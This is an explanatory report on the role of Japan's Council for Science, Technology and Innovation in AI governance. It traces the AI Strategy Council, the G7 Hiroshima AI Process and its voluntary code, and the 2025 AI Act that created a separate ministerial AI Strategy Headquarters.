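# Japan's Council for Science, Technology and Innovation in AI governance since 2023

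## What is the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, and how was AI policy steered before 2023?

The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI) is an advisory council in Japan's Cabinet Office, which helps the Prime Minister with matters that cut across ministries. The Prime Minister chairs the council, and its members are ministers and outside experts. It advises on the government's long-term science plan, how to divide science budgets and staff, and the merits of very large research projects. The government founded it in January 2001 as the Council for Science and Technology Policy and reorganised it under its present name in May 2014, according to *Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (CSTI)*, a profile by the German research portal Kooperation International.

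Other bodies have led on AI since 2023, although it seems to fall within CSTI's brief. The first was the AI Strategy Council, a panel of experts. It was followed by the AI Strategy Headquarters, which was set up under a 2025 AI law and consists of all Cabinet ministers. Whether this was a demotion for CSTI depends on how much of AI policy it ran before 2023.

### Members and powers

CSTI's legal basis is Articles 26 to 36 of the Act for Establishment of the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, 1999, in Japanese). The Prime Minister can consult the council on basic science policy and on the conditions that help research turn into products. The Prime Minister or another minister can consult it on how to allocate budgets, people and other resources. The council also evaluates research projects of national importance and gives its opinions to the ministers concerned. It can give opinions without being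 asked, according to the Cabinet Office's *Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP): Overview* (2019).

Article 35 also gives CSTI the right to ask the heads of ministries for documents, views and explanations. CSTI advises and coordinates. It has never regulated AI companies and could not do so under this Act, because none of these eleven articles lets it license, inspect, fine or give orders to anyone.

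Besides the chair, the council has up to fourteen members. The Chief Cabinet Secretary (the minister who coordinates the government's business for the Prime Minister) and the minister for science and technology policy are automatically members. The Prime Minister chooses which other ministers and agency heads join, and appoints the experts for three-year terms with the consent of both houses of the Diet, Japan's parliament. Experts must fill at least half the seats, although the Cabinet Office's older English version of the Act (1999) says "not more than" half, the reverse of the Japanese.

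The minutes of the council's June 2024 meeting illustrate how this works in practice (Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, 2024). Fourteen members were listed: six ministers, seven experts and the president of the Science Council of Japan. The meeting lasted 38 minutes, including a demonstration of a robotic suitcase that guides blind people. Sanae Takaichi, then the science minister, presented a finished draft of the year's Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government's annual programme for science and innovation. Each expert made a short statement, followed by several ministers. Takaichi then asked whether the draft could stand as the council's formal reply, and nobody objected. Prime Minister Kishida told ministers to carry out the strategy once the Cabinet had adopted it.

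So the plenary approves a text, and the Cabinet turns it into government policy. Somebody else has to write it.

### The secretariat behind the council

Much of that work falls to the Secretariat of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy (the STI Secretariat), which is staffed by civil servants in the Cabinet Office. It prepares CSTI's meetings and issued the 2024 minutes. Before the secretariat had its current name, a Cabinet Order of 2000 gave the council's administration to a director-general for science and technology policy.

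The council and its secretariat are legally distinct but easy to confuse, since Japanese documents sometimes use "CSTI" where it can only mean the secretariat's staff. CSTI's members hold seats that the Act defines. The secretariat's officials are Cabinet Office employees who can also work for other bodies, and by 2022 they were already doing so on AI.

### What "command tower" means

Japanese officials describe CSTI as a *shirei-to* (literally "command tower"), a body that sets direction for several ministries and coordinates them. In its *FY2015 Policy on Allocating Budgets and Other Resources for Science and Technology* (2014), written just after its name changed, the council said the time had come for it to act fully as the command tower of science and innovation policy.

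CSTI advises and coordinates more than it gives orders. *Japan's Administrative Structure for Science and Technology* (2025), a chart by the education and science ministry, describes it as a "forum of wisdom" that assists the Prime Minister, puts forward basic plans and coordinates. The ministries draw up the detailed plans for their own fields and oversee the research institutes.

CSTI has several tools for making this coordination effective. One is the STI Basic Plan, the government's multi-year plan for all science, technology and innovation, which is based on Article 12 of the *Basic Act on Science, Technology, and Innovation* (1995, Japanese Law Translation version). The plan sets a very broad direction. *Development of Science, Technology and Innovation Policy* (2026), from the education and science ministry, summarises the sixth plan's aim for AI as a society in which anyone could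 use data and AI with confidence, which a ministry could reconcile with a great many programmes.

The council has more influence through its budget guidance, though it can only advise on ministries' spending. Around 2010, it adopted a list of priorities each year for the year ahead. Its expert members then questioned ministries about their proposals and graded them, and the grades went into the budget negotiations, according to the Cabinet Office's *On the Policy for Allocating Budgets and Other Resources for Science and Technology*.

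In 2013 the council gained its own budget role. Its *FY2014 Policy on Allocating Budgets and Other Resources for Science and Technology* (2013) announced two research programmes, including the Cross-ministerial Strategic Innovation Promotion Program (SIP). According to the Cabinet Office (2018), CSTI chooses SIP's themes, programme directors and budgets from the top down. The budget line that funds the programme was 32.5 billion yen in fiscal 2014 and 28 billion in 2018. CSTI comes closest to directing ministries through SIP, because it decides where the money goes and ministries join projects on its terms. But this power covers only research spending, so it doesn't let CSTI decide how hospitals or banks may use AI.

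At least one specialist thinks the council's coordinating role has weakened. In a March 2024 lecture, *Review of Japan's Basic Issues in STI Policy (3)*, Hirasawa (2024) described the council's position as "drastically changed" and discussed ways to restore its coordinating function. The criticism concerned science policy as a whole, so doubts about CSTI's control were not limited to AI.

### A new council over the command towers

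Part of the difficulty was that Japan had several coordinating bodies. By 2018, besides CSTI, it had separate headquarters for information technology, intellectual property, health and medicine, space, and the oceans, each with a minister in charge and its own plan. One politician, Masaji Matsuyama, was responsible for four of the six bodies, including CSTI. AI cut across most of these fields. A medical AI system, for example, needs health data, network infrastructure and rules on intellectual property.

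The first attempt at a remedy stayed inside CSTI. In January 2018 the Prime Minister, as chair of CSTI, used its *On Holding the "Innovation Strategy Coordination Meeting"* (2018) to create a coordinating meeting of ministers under CSTI, led by the Chief Cabinet Secretary. On 25 July the Prime Minister replaced it with the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (Innovation Strategy Promotion Council for short). The founding decision, the Cabinet Office's *On Establishing the Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council* (2018), tasked the new body with coordinating all six command towers and a council on geospatial information.

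Hiroto Izumi, an adviser to the Prime Minister, explained the reasoning at the first meeting (Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, 2018). He said CSTI had led the drafting of the first Integrated Innovation Strategy, but carrying it out depended on closer cooperation among the command towers and ministries, so the government wanted the Chief Cabinet Secretary at the centre. This makes sense because CSTI was itself one of the bodies that needed coordinating, and the minister for space or health had no particular reason to defer to it.

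The change moved CSTI down in the hierarchy. Until that summer, the coordinating meeting had been under CSTI. The slides that the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council (2018) used at its launch show CSTI as one of six boxes in a row beneath the new council.

The new council's membership was also different. It included every Cabinet minister except the Prime Minister, and no experts. Outside advice came from small groups on particular topics. Under the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *On Establishing "Expert Meetings for Strengthening and Promoting Innovation Policy"* (2018), the Chief Cabinet Secretary chose the groups' members, and the groups met in private unless their chair decided otherwise.

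The group for AI was the AI Strategy Implementation Council. Its three members were Yuichiro Anzai, a former president of Keio University, who chaired it; Hiroaki Kitano, the head of Sony Computer Science Laboratories; and Atsushi Shinjo, a professor at Keio. All three appeared before the ministers at an eighteen-minute meeting on 28 September 2018. According to the minutes (Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, 2018), Anzai told the ministers that Japan was behind the United States, China, Europe and Singapore, that each ministry was acting on its own, and that AI strategy needed a command tower. Kitano said the group had been a little surprised to find no policy design based on an overall picture.

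Yoshihide Suga, then Chief Cabinet Secretary, responded to the request immediately by asking a team of senior officials and the AI Strategy Implementation Council to exercise "the command tower function" for AI strategy and draw up a package of policies. Neither body was part of CSTI. Matsuyama, speaking as science minister, mentioned CSTI only in connection with its research programmes. This happened nearly five years before the government set up the AI Strategy Council.

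### Who decided the main AI documents

The *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* were the first major product of this arrangement. They set out seven principles based on three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability): human-centredness, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. Some of the content is firm, such as the requirement under the human-centric principle that the use of AI must not infringe fundamental rights under the constitution and international standards, but the principles carry no penalties. The Cabinet Office's official English text recommends a "non-regulatory, non-binding framework" for the companion rules that developers and businesses were to write for themselves.

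The Japanese cover of *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* (2019) lists the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council as the deciding body and 29 March 2019 as the date. According to the appendix, the AI Strategy Implementation Council (called the "AI Strategy Expert Meeting for Strength and Promotion of the Innovation" in the English text) created a drafting group of 25 people in February 2019, under Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo. The group was to propose its text directly to the ministers, and the process the appendix describes did not include CSTI. One member of the group was Yutaka Matsuo, who later chaired the AI Strategy Council.

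*AI Strategy 2019* (2019) followed on 11 June 2019, again with the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's name on the cover. It was largely a programme for education, research and industry. By 2025 Japan was to train 250,000 people a year to apply AI in their own specialities and 2,000 a year as experts, and every university student was to learn the basics. The strategy lists the bodies responsible for each measure by abbreviation, and it names CSTI alongside the education and industry ministries for the creation of a government certificate for university courses in mathematics, data science and AI. That is day-to-day administrative work, so "CSTI" here presumably means the Cabinet Office staff rather than the Prime Minister's council. A year later the AI Strategy Implementation Council reviewed progress, according to the cover of the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy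 2019 (June 2020 follow-up edition)* (2020).

CSTI had more control over the annual Integrated Innovation Strategy than over the AI strategy. According to the Cabinet Office's *Follow-up to "AI Strategy 2019" (Draft)* (2020), the Cabinet adopted the 2019 edition ten days after *AI Strategy 2019*, and that edition ranked AI with biotechnology and quantum technology as a foundation for all other innovation. CSTI's plenary took up the 2022 and 2024 editions, so it could comment on AI every year, though this gave it a weaker position than writing the AI strategy itself would have.

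The order of events is best documented for *AI Strategy 2022*. In September 2021 the three members of the AI Strategy Implementation Council approved a new drafting panel without meeting in person, according to the council's *Summary of the Eighth Meeting* (2021). Kitano chaired the panel. STI Secretariat staff served as its secretariat, and one of them also held a post in the Cabinet Secretariat, according to an attendance list of the New AI Strategy Review Panel. The draft that reached ministers in April 2022, the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's *AI Strategy 2022 (Draft)* (2022), left the day of the decision blank but already named that council, once again, as the deciding body. The Innovation Strategy Promotion Council's minutes (2022) show that it met for twenty minutes on 22 April.

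CSTI took up *AI Strategy 2022* on 2 June, as the fourth agenda item of a 31-minute plenary, according to the minutes of the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation (2022). The STI Secretariat had already issued a summary, the Cabinet Office's *Overview of AI Strategy 2022* (2022), dated April. The sequence suggests that the strategy was already settled when it was reported to CSTI.

The new strategy added disaster and pandemic response to the earlier goals and put more weight on getting companies to use AI. The Cabinet Office's *Summary of AI Strategy 2022 (Draft)* (2022) briefly mentions large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, in a plan for the communications ministry to collect and build Japanese-language datasets and models.

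Practical guidance for businesses came from the ministries. The industry ministry had written guidelines on AI and data contracts by 2018, and it also supported guidelines on the quality of machine-learning systems. Later, it and the communications ministry jointly issued a single set of AI guidelines for business.

CSTI's lead on AI was therefore already partly indirect before 2023. It funded research and could comment through the annual strategy, but the documents that defined Japan's AI policy went through another council, the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. For ministers and officials, this separation was largely on paper, since the science minister was deputy to that council's chair and the same Cabinet Office staff did much of the drafting. It did change the role of experts, who fill at least half the seats on CSTI and are appointed with the Diet's consent. On AI, ministers alone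 made the decisions, advised by three people chosen by the Chief Cabinet Secretary.

In 2023, the government added the AI Strategy Council and showed the new arrangement in a one-page chart, the communications ministry's *New Structure for Considering AI*. The chart includes the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, the three-member AI Strategy Implementation Council and the new expert body, but not CSTI.

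## What did the AI Strategy Council and the Hiroshima AI Process change?

The AI Strategy Council was a panel of eight outside experts who advised the Japanese government on AI from May 2023 to June 2025. It started work in the same month as the Hiroshima AI Process, in which the G7, chaired by Japan that year, sought to agree principles and a code of conduct for advanced AI. The experts sometimes spoke to the Prime Minister directly, whereas the three-member group of 2018 had addressed the Chief Cabinet Secretary and other ministers. The Hiroshima process also gave Japan a set of international rules to promote. But ministers and officials still made the decisions, and one of the main routes for the panel's advice was the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the annual programme that goes before CSTI.

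### How the council began

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party moved first. On 3 February 2023, two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the party formed a project team on AI under the lawmaker Masaaki Taira, according to Yutaka Matsuo's slides *Trends in Generative AI and Japan's Prospects* (2024). The team published its *AI White Paper* (2023) in April. The government's AI strategy was only a year old, but the team wanted a new one that would increase AI development in Japan, widen its use in government and business, and take a new approach to regulation. The paper quoted Matsuo, a University of Tokyo professor, who thought AI would probably affect nearly all white-collar work. It also quoted Hiroaki Kitano of Sony, one of the three experts who had advised ministers on AI since 2018. Both joined the new AI Strategy Council in May.

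Civil servants from across the government were also already at work in the AI Strategy Team, which first met on 24 April. The team's minutes (2023) list Hideki Murai, an adviser to the Prime Minister, as its leader, and members from the Digital Agency, the privacy regulator and several ministries. Three members came from the STI Secretariat, including its head. At the 25-minute meeting, the team discussed how ministries should handle ChatGPT and what Japan was preparing for the G7.

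Prime Minister Kishida announced the AI Strategy Council on 9 May, at a meeting with six young business leaders. Jiji Press (2023) reported that Kishida considered keeping up with the speed of AI a big issue for the government. The council met two days later.

Yutaka Matsuo chaired the AI Strategy Council. Three other members were academics: Arisa Ema and Yoshihiro Kawahara of the University of Tokyo, and Shinichi Yamaguchi of the International University of Japan. Atsushi Okada was a lawyer. The other three ran companies: Kitano at Sony Research, Kunihiro Tanaka at the cloud provider Sakura Internet, and Yohei Sadoshima at Cork, an agency for manga artists and writers.

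The Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the First AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2023) give the members' opinions without names. One member thought it unproductive to argue over whether Japan should have hard law on AI or none. Another wanted Japan to build a language model at least as large as GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, because regulators who had only seen such systems from outside might write bad rules. A third warned that the more Japan used foreign AI, the more money would leave the country. This member said Japan had a 4.7 trillion yen deficit in information services, and that cloud services alone could push it towards 10 trillion by 2030. At the next meeting, a member put the figures at 3 trillion and 8 trillion.

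### What the council could decide

The government created the AI Strategy Council by reorganising the three-member AI Strategy Implementation Council, according to *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), a translated report published by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The earlier council had worked under the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council. The government's 2023 chart shows the new council alongside the same ministers, outside CSTI.

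Later records are consistent with the chart. The OECD's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* (2025), its entry for the council's first paper, names the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council as the responsible organisation and classes the paper as non-binding. In February 2025 the AI Strategy Council and the AI Institutional Study Group, which was working on possible legislation, produced a joint interim report. Members of the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council received the report in writing without holding a meeting, according to that council's minutes (2025).

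The AI Strategy Council's experts controlled the wording of their own paper. On 26 May 2023, after an hour with ministers, they stayed two more hours by themselves and settled the final text, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Second AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2023). But the council's papers were not binding, so it depended on ministers to put its views into policy. At the first meeting, Kishida told the AI Strategy Team to get ministries working together and promised to reflect the council's results in the Integrated Innovation Strategy, the government's annual economic guidelines and international rule-making. At the second, science minister Sanae Takaichi promised to put the members' points into policy documents.

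### The Tentative Summary

The AI Strategy Council published its *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* on 26 May, fifteen days after its first meeting. In the official English outline, the members gave five reasons why generative AI suits Japan: strong research, a positive image of robots and AI, a rapidly shrinking workforce, a great need to digitalise, and "sensitivity and creativity". The case rested partly on need, since AI might relieve the workforce and digitalisation problems. The claim about research was open to question, because a member had told the first meeting that Japan was behind in research and development.

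The outline lists seven risks:

- leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data
- more sophisticated and easier crime
- social confusion from disinformation
- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- the handling of AI in education
- copyright infringement
- unemployment

The list omits emotional manipulation and dependence on chatbots, although a member had raised both that day. The members promised only to try to identify longer-term dangers.

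The members wanted regulation to start with existing law. Developers, providers and users would begin by assessing their own risks. Where current laws and guidelines covered a problem, the government should act immediately, for instance by making the rules better known. It should consider new measures only where existing law might fall short, and after looking at what other countries were doing. The members also wanted companies to disclose more, and suggested that the government consider outside certification and audits when it revised its guidelines.

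Copyright is an example of this approach. As JST explained, Japanese law generally lets developers train AI on copyrighted works without permission, but someone who publishes an AI-made image can infringe copyright if the image resembles an existing work and depends on it. Members of the council called the law balanced, but one feared that Japanese companies would hold back out of respect for creators while foreign companies trained on Japanese works and took the market.

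To speed up the use of AI, the members wanted shared data systems in fields such as medicine, nursing care, education, finance and manufacturing. They also wanted the government to try generative AI while guarding against leaks, and they wanted people of all ages to learn to use it.

They thought the government's most important job in AI development was to provide computing power and data, especially Japanese-language data. Electricity for the computers was a problem, so they suggested using regional data centres. Private companies were to build the models, with public support that interfered with the market as little as possible.

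After the council began its work, the government's AI budget rose 44%, to about 164 billion yen in fiscal 2024, according to Matsuo's slides. The council can't take all the credit, because economy minister Yasutoshi Nishimura had already promised, in a written statement for its first meeting, to use the previous year's supplementary budget to expand a public AI computing facility and support private ones. On computing power, the council's experts were partly endorsing plans that a ministry already had.

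### Into CSTI's strategy and the business guidelines

The clearest link between the council and CSTI is the Integrated Innovation Strategy. On 22 May 2024 the council discussed a draft of the 2024 edition's AI section, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Ninth AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2024). The draft was not public. Like the Tentative Summary, the published text, in the Cabinet Office's *Integrated Innovation Strategy 2024: AI Section*, calls for computing power, high-quality Japanese data and wider use of AI, with safeguards against disinformation and crime. It also names the Hiroshima AI Process as Japan's means of leading internationally.

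CSTI approved the complete strategy the following month. It kept its formal role, but a different group of experts had already discussed the AI section with ministers. The STI Secretariat was involved in both stages, since it served CSTI and its officials sat on the AI Strategy Team.

The communications and economy ministries wrote the *AI Guidelines for Business*, which merged and updated their separate guidance for companies. Chizuru Suga, an economy ministry official, said at an April 2024 roundtable published by the Japan Economic Foundation that the ministries put more than 100 experts on a mailing list, brought a draft to the AI Strategy Council at the end of 2023, and took public comments before finishing the text. Version 1.0 came out on 19 April 2024.

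### The Hiroshima AI Process, step by step

At the end of April 2023, G7 digital ministers agreed to create a forum on generative AI. The G7 leaders took this up at their Hiroshima summit in May and called it the Hiroshima AI Process. *G7 officials to hold first meeting on AI regulation next week* (Komiya, 2023) reported the plan as Japan's communications minister, Takeaki Matsumoto, described it. Officials would hold their first meeting on 30 May, on intellectual property, disinformation and governance. They would ask for input from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that researches and compares policy, and hoped to have suggestions for the leaders by the end of the year.

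On 30 October 2023 G7 leaders issued a set of guiding principles and a more detailed code of conduct. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* offers "voluntary guidance" to developers of the most advanced systems and recommends a risk-based approach. According to Matsuo's slides summarising the code, developers should look for and reduce risks before release, and deal with weaknesses and misuse afterwards. They should also publish what their systems can and cannot do, share information about incidents, keep their systems secure, and develop watermarks or other ways to help people recognise AI-made content. The code also covers safety research, technical standards, personal data and intellectual property.

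In December 2023 the leaders endorsed a wider policy framework that included both texts. Eleven of its principles are for developers, and a twelfth, on trustworthy and responsible use, applies to everyone involved with AI.

In May 2024 Kishida launched the Friends Group, a voluntary group of countries that support the process, to win backing beyond the G7. It began with about 50 countries and regions, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. Akinai's *G7 Digital Ministers Issue Chair's Statement on Frontier AI Safety* (2026), citing ministry figures, reports that the group had 69 countries plus the European Union by August 2026, and that 52 companies and other organisations had joined a supporting Partners' Community by October. The group's plan for 2026 again consists of voluntary actions, according to the communications ministry's *Outcome of the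 Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether companies were following the code, as the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024) explains. This led to a standard questionnaire, launched on 7 February 2025, which organisations answer for publication on the OECD's website. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the first round produced 25 reports.

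A simpler second version followed on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for organisations that build models, build applications or only use AI, and it covers AI agents. More than 50 organisations promised to complete it, according to the OECD (2026). By 19 November, the OECD's public list had 35 reports for 2026, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in Korea. Mistral AI and SoftBank had promised reports under the new version, but neither had a 2026 report on the list. Akinai pointed out that seven of the first 31 reports came from Japanese companies, the same number as in April 2025.

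### Who ran it for Japan

The communications ministry did most of the work on the Hiroshima AI Process. Its minister announced the G7 talks, and the ministry now runs the process's website and hosts the Friends Group's meetings in Tokyo. Suga, who worked for the economy ministry, said that the communications ministry's earlier work on global AI policy had helped Japan win other countries' trust as chair. The foreign ministry also took part. One of its officials attended the AI Strategy Team's discussion of the summit's results on 22 May 2023, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Fourth AI Strategy Team Meeting* (2023).

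The AI Strategy Council had a smaller part in the Hiroshima AI Process than some accounts suggest. At the same roundtable, the moderator introduced Matsuo as chair of the council "which compiled the Hiroshima AI Process". The minutes don't support this. Matsumoto told the council in May 2023 that its debates would matter a great deal for Japan's leadership of the talks, but the items on its later agendas were reports. In September it heard about a ministerial meeting, and on 7 November it heard about the leaders' statement, which the G7 had issued eight days earlier, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the Sixth AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2023). Matsuo also helped to present Japan's policy abroad, and gave the keynote at the Friends Group's first in-person meeting, in February 2025.

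CSTI does not appear as a participant in any of these records. It was connected through people with other roles: Kishida, who chaired it as Prime Minister; the science minister; and the STI Secretariat officials on the AI Strategy Team, where the communications ministry explained the G7 preparations.

### Does a voluntary code work?

The main criticism is that companies can ignore the code, or say they follow it when they don't. The OECD does not check the reports before publishing them, and it warns that taking part does not certify compliance. No Chinese developer is on its list. Sara Hooker, then head of research at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that took part, questioned how actionable voluntary commitments would be in the long run, according to MLex.

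Supporters reply that public reports create some accountability where no binding law exists. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this case and describes the process as a "third way" that relies on openness more than enforcement. Hooker also saw value in asking every company the same questions. Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI Safety Institute, said at the 2024 roundtable that laws take time to come into force, while a government can update guidelines as the technology changes.

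The reply is stronger on transparency than on compliance. Standard questions make it easier to compare companies and notice what they leave out, but readers must still take the answers on trust. The G7 has so far kept to the voluntary approach. On 20 October 2026, its digital ministers discussed cyberattacks, misuse and loss of control involving the most advanced models. Akinai reported that they listed the reporting framework among existing efforts to build on, in voluntary cooperation with developers. They also considered a high-level group to coordinate their work but did not decide to create one.

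### The council's last meeting

The AI Strategy Council met for the fourteenth and last time on 2 June 2025, five days after the Diet passed the AI Act. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba attended. The half-hour meeting had two agenda items, the new law and the AI section of the Integrated Innovation Strategy 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's *Minutes of the 14th AI Strategy Council Meeting* (2025).

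One member defended the law's lack of penalties, arguing that in unclear cases the threat of punishment can make authorities more reluctant to act, whereas a law without penalties leaves authorities and companies freer to raise problems early. Hideto Kawasaki, parliamentary vice-minister at the communications ministry, wanted the government to draw on the Hiroshima reports when it gathered information under the Act, partly to save companies from reporting twice.

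Science minister Minoru Kiuchi described the AI section of the strategy as groundwork for the AI Basic Plan, a separate government-wide plan that the Act requires. Ishiba wanted that plan by winter. He wanted it to include a vision of how AI would change daily life, especially outside the big cities, and measures to make Japan more competitive in combining AI with robots. A new AI Strategy Headquarters and expert panel were to be in place by autumn, and Ishiba asked the council's members to keep helping there.

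## Why did the 2025 AI Act create a new headquarters instead of using CSTI?

The AI Act, Japan's 2025 law on AI research and use, created the AI Strategy Headquarters mainly because the government considered CSTI's legal basis too narrow. Officials argued that CSTI dealt with AI as a matter of science and innovation, whereas AI policy also had to cover everyday use and national security. But the Act gave the headquarters' administrative work to the STI Secretariat, which already served CSTI.

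### From pledge to bill

Shigeru Ishiba became Prime Minister in October 2024. In a policy speech on 4 October, he promised to make AI easier to develop and use in Japan and to strengthen the government's central coordination of AI policy.

The AI Institutional Study Group, an expert group the government had set up that July under the AI Strategy Council, was already considering whether Japan needed an AI law. Yutaka Matsuo chaired both bodies. The study group's fourteen members included lawyers, academics, business representatives and a consumer adviser. In August and September they heard from 15 companies, experts and public bodies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and the city of Kobe.

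The study group and the AI Strategy Council published their joint *Interim Report* (2025) on 4 February. They wanted a stronger command tower because AI research, development and use now happened almost at the same time, and the people involved depended on one another. Many ministries needed to take part, since AI could improve public services but also had criminal and military uses. They wanted the command tower to draw up a strategy or basic plan, and its power to ask ministries for cooperation to be set out in law. In their passage on the command tower, they did not mention CSTI or specify which body should take the role.

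The STI Secretariat was already planning a new headquarters in November 2024, when its draft explanation of the bill left part of the body's name blank. The study group first discussed a draft of the interim report on 26 December. That day, Ishiba announced an AI Strategy Headquarters made up of all ministers and asked for a bill, according to the *Minutes of the Joint Meeting of the AI Strategy Council and AI Institutional Study Group* (2024). Public consultation on the draft report began the next day and drew 4,557 comments, according to the *Results of the Call for Opinions* (2025). The experts supported a stronger command tower, but the idea of a separate headquarters seems to have come from the government.

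The Cabinet submitted the bill to the lower house on 28 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws.

### The case against using CSTI

The STI Secretariat set out the reasons for bypassing CSTI in its *Explanatory Material for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau* (December 2024). The bureau checks government bills before the Cabinet approves them. The November, December and January versions are drafting papers, not public statements of policy. They became public later and are hosted on a Japanese lawyer's website.

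The secretariat argued that the Basic Act on Science, Technology and Innovation covered only the promotion of research and development, and that the Basic Act on the Formation of a Digital Society covered only the use of information through digital technology. Neither existing law had provisions on national security, although AI has both civilian and military uses.

This division was a problem because AI develops so quickly. The secretariat explained that most technologies move from basic research to applied research, then to a working system and finally to use, but that with AI these stages are short and run in parallel. Its example was a breakthrough in basic research on large language models, which led to generative AI and its rapid spread. The government therefore needed to plan for the whole process, and the secretariat thought that bodies created for science policy or digital policy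 could not do so.

The paper names CSTI and the Digital Society Promotion Council, the equivalent body for digital policy, both of which already handled some AI measures for their own purposes. The secretariat wanted the law to make clear that the new headquarters, rather than either council, would be the command tower for AI, and quoted Ishiba's October pledge in support.

The January 2025 version makes the same case, often in the same words, and adds an explanation of each article. It also gives the headquarters a more active role. Under the December version, the headquarters would "study and deliberate" on the planning of important measures, which is close to what an advisory council does. Under the January version, it would plan and draft the measures itself.

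### How the Act works

The upper house passed the bill on 28 May 2025. The governing parties and three opposition parties, including the Constitutional Democratic Party, voted for it, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). The Act partially took effect on 4 June, and its provisions on the headquarters took effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's page on the Act.

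The AI Act leaves the science law in place. Under Article 1, AI measures are to work alongside measures under the science and digital laws. Article 3 adds AI-specific principles to those already in the two laws: Japan should keep the ability to develop AI itself, make its AI industry more competitive, plan AI research and use together, ensure transparency, and try to lead international cooperation.

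Several articles then give the government tasks:

- Article 13 requires guidelines in line with international norms. The drafters had the Hiroshima AI Process in mind.
- Article 16 requires the government to gather information on AI, analyse cases in which its misuse has harmed people's rights, and offer companies and others guidance, advice and information.
- Article 17 requires it to take an active part in writing international norms.
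- Article 18 requires a government-wide AI Basic Plan. The headquarters drafts it, and the Prime Minister asks the Cabinet to adopt it.

In the January paper, the secretariat explained that the Article 13 guidelines could be non-binding because existing international norms did not require governments to impose binding rules.

Articles 19 to 25 create the headquarters. Article 19 places it under the Cabinet, whereas CSTI is a council in the Cabinet Office. Under Article 20, the headquarters drafts the AI Basic Plan and promotes its implementation, plans other important AI measures, and coordinates them across the government. The Prime Minister chairs it, the Chief Cabinet Secretary and a minister for AI strategy are the deputies, and every other minister is a member.

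Article 25 lets the headquarters ask ministries, local governments and public research institutes for documents, opinions, explanations and other help, and anyone else when it particularly needs to. CSTI can already ask ministries for much the same things, so the main change is that the headquarters can ask more organisations. Like CSTI, the headquarters has no power under the Act to fine or license AI companies.

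Under Article 26, the Cabinet Office handles the headquarters' work. The secretariat argued in January that AI, as a permanent and specialised subject, suited the Cabinet Office better than the Cabinet Secretariat, which directly supports the Prime Minister and Cabinet. It pointed to a 2015 law that had moved the staff for intellectual property, ocean and space policy from the Cabinet Secretariat to the Cabinet Office, while their headquarters stayed under the Cabinet.

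A supplementary provision then adds AI to the STI Secretariat's duties under Article 40-4 of the Cabinet Office's founding law. In December, the secretariat justified this by saying that AI work was, for the time being, largely about promoting research, had much in common with science and innovation policy, and needed to be carried out together with it.

The secretariat stressed how far AI policy went beyond research when explaining why CSTI should not lead, but stressed how much of it was research when explaining why the secretariat itself should do the work. These arguments are in tension, though they can be reconciled because officials can take on new subjects more easily than a council can change its legal purpose. But the secretariat was also making the case for its own role.

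### A body without experts

Experts hold at least half of CSTI's seats, whereas the headquarters consists only of ministers. The Act does not require an expert panel, although the drafters expected the headquarters to use Article 25 to hear from outside specialists. The government later set up a panel, but its members have no seats in the headquarters.

This makes it easier for the headquarters to commit the government to a policy, since the ministers who must carry out the AI Basic Plan also help to draft it. However, it also reduces independent scrutiny, because experts who advise the headquarters depend on ministers to take up their objections to a draft, whereas experts on CSTI can object as full members.

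### Was a new headquarters necessary?

The drafters had plenty of precedents. Japan already had separate laws for space and for health and medicine, although both fields also come under science policy. The 2014 health law was the closest match because it covers both research and practical use, and the drafters used it as a reference for the AI bill. They modelled the headquarters' duties on those of the Intellectual Property Strategy Headquarters, created under a 2002 law.

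The precedents show that a separate headquarters was a normal choice in Japan, but it was not the only one. The government could have asked the Diet to widen CSTI's remit and add national security to it. The December paper does not discuss this option. Its interpretation of the science law is also narrow, although elsewhere it calls the law's concepts of science and innovation very broad. CSTI's remit already extends beyond research to advising on the conditions that help turn research into products.

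CSTI's membership was a bigger obstacle, although the drafters did not rely on this argument. CSTI reserves seats for experts, so at most seven ministers besides the Prime Minister can join. Ishiba wanted the whole Cabinet to take part, which would have required the government to turn CSTI into a very different council.

The secretariat also left out the most obvious comparison, the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, which had decided the main AI strategies. That council is based on a Prime Minister's decision rather than a law. The AI Strategy Headquarters has almost the same members, is chaired by the Prime Minister, and has powers set out in an Act. In practice it looks more like a stronger version of that council than a replacement for CSTI.

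But each new command tower is one more body to coordinate. The government had created the Innovation Strategy Promotion Council because it already had six command towers to coordinate. *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the AI headquarters may create "new vertical divisions and fragmentation of authority within the cabinet".

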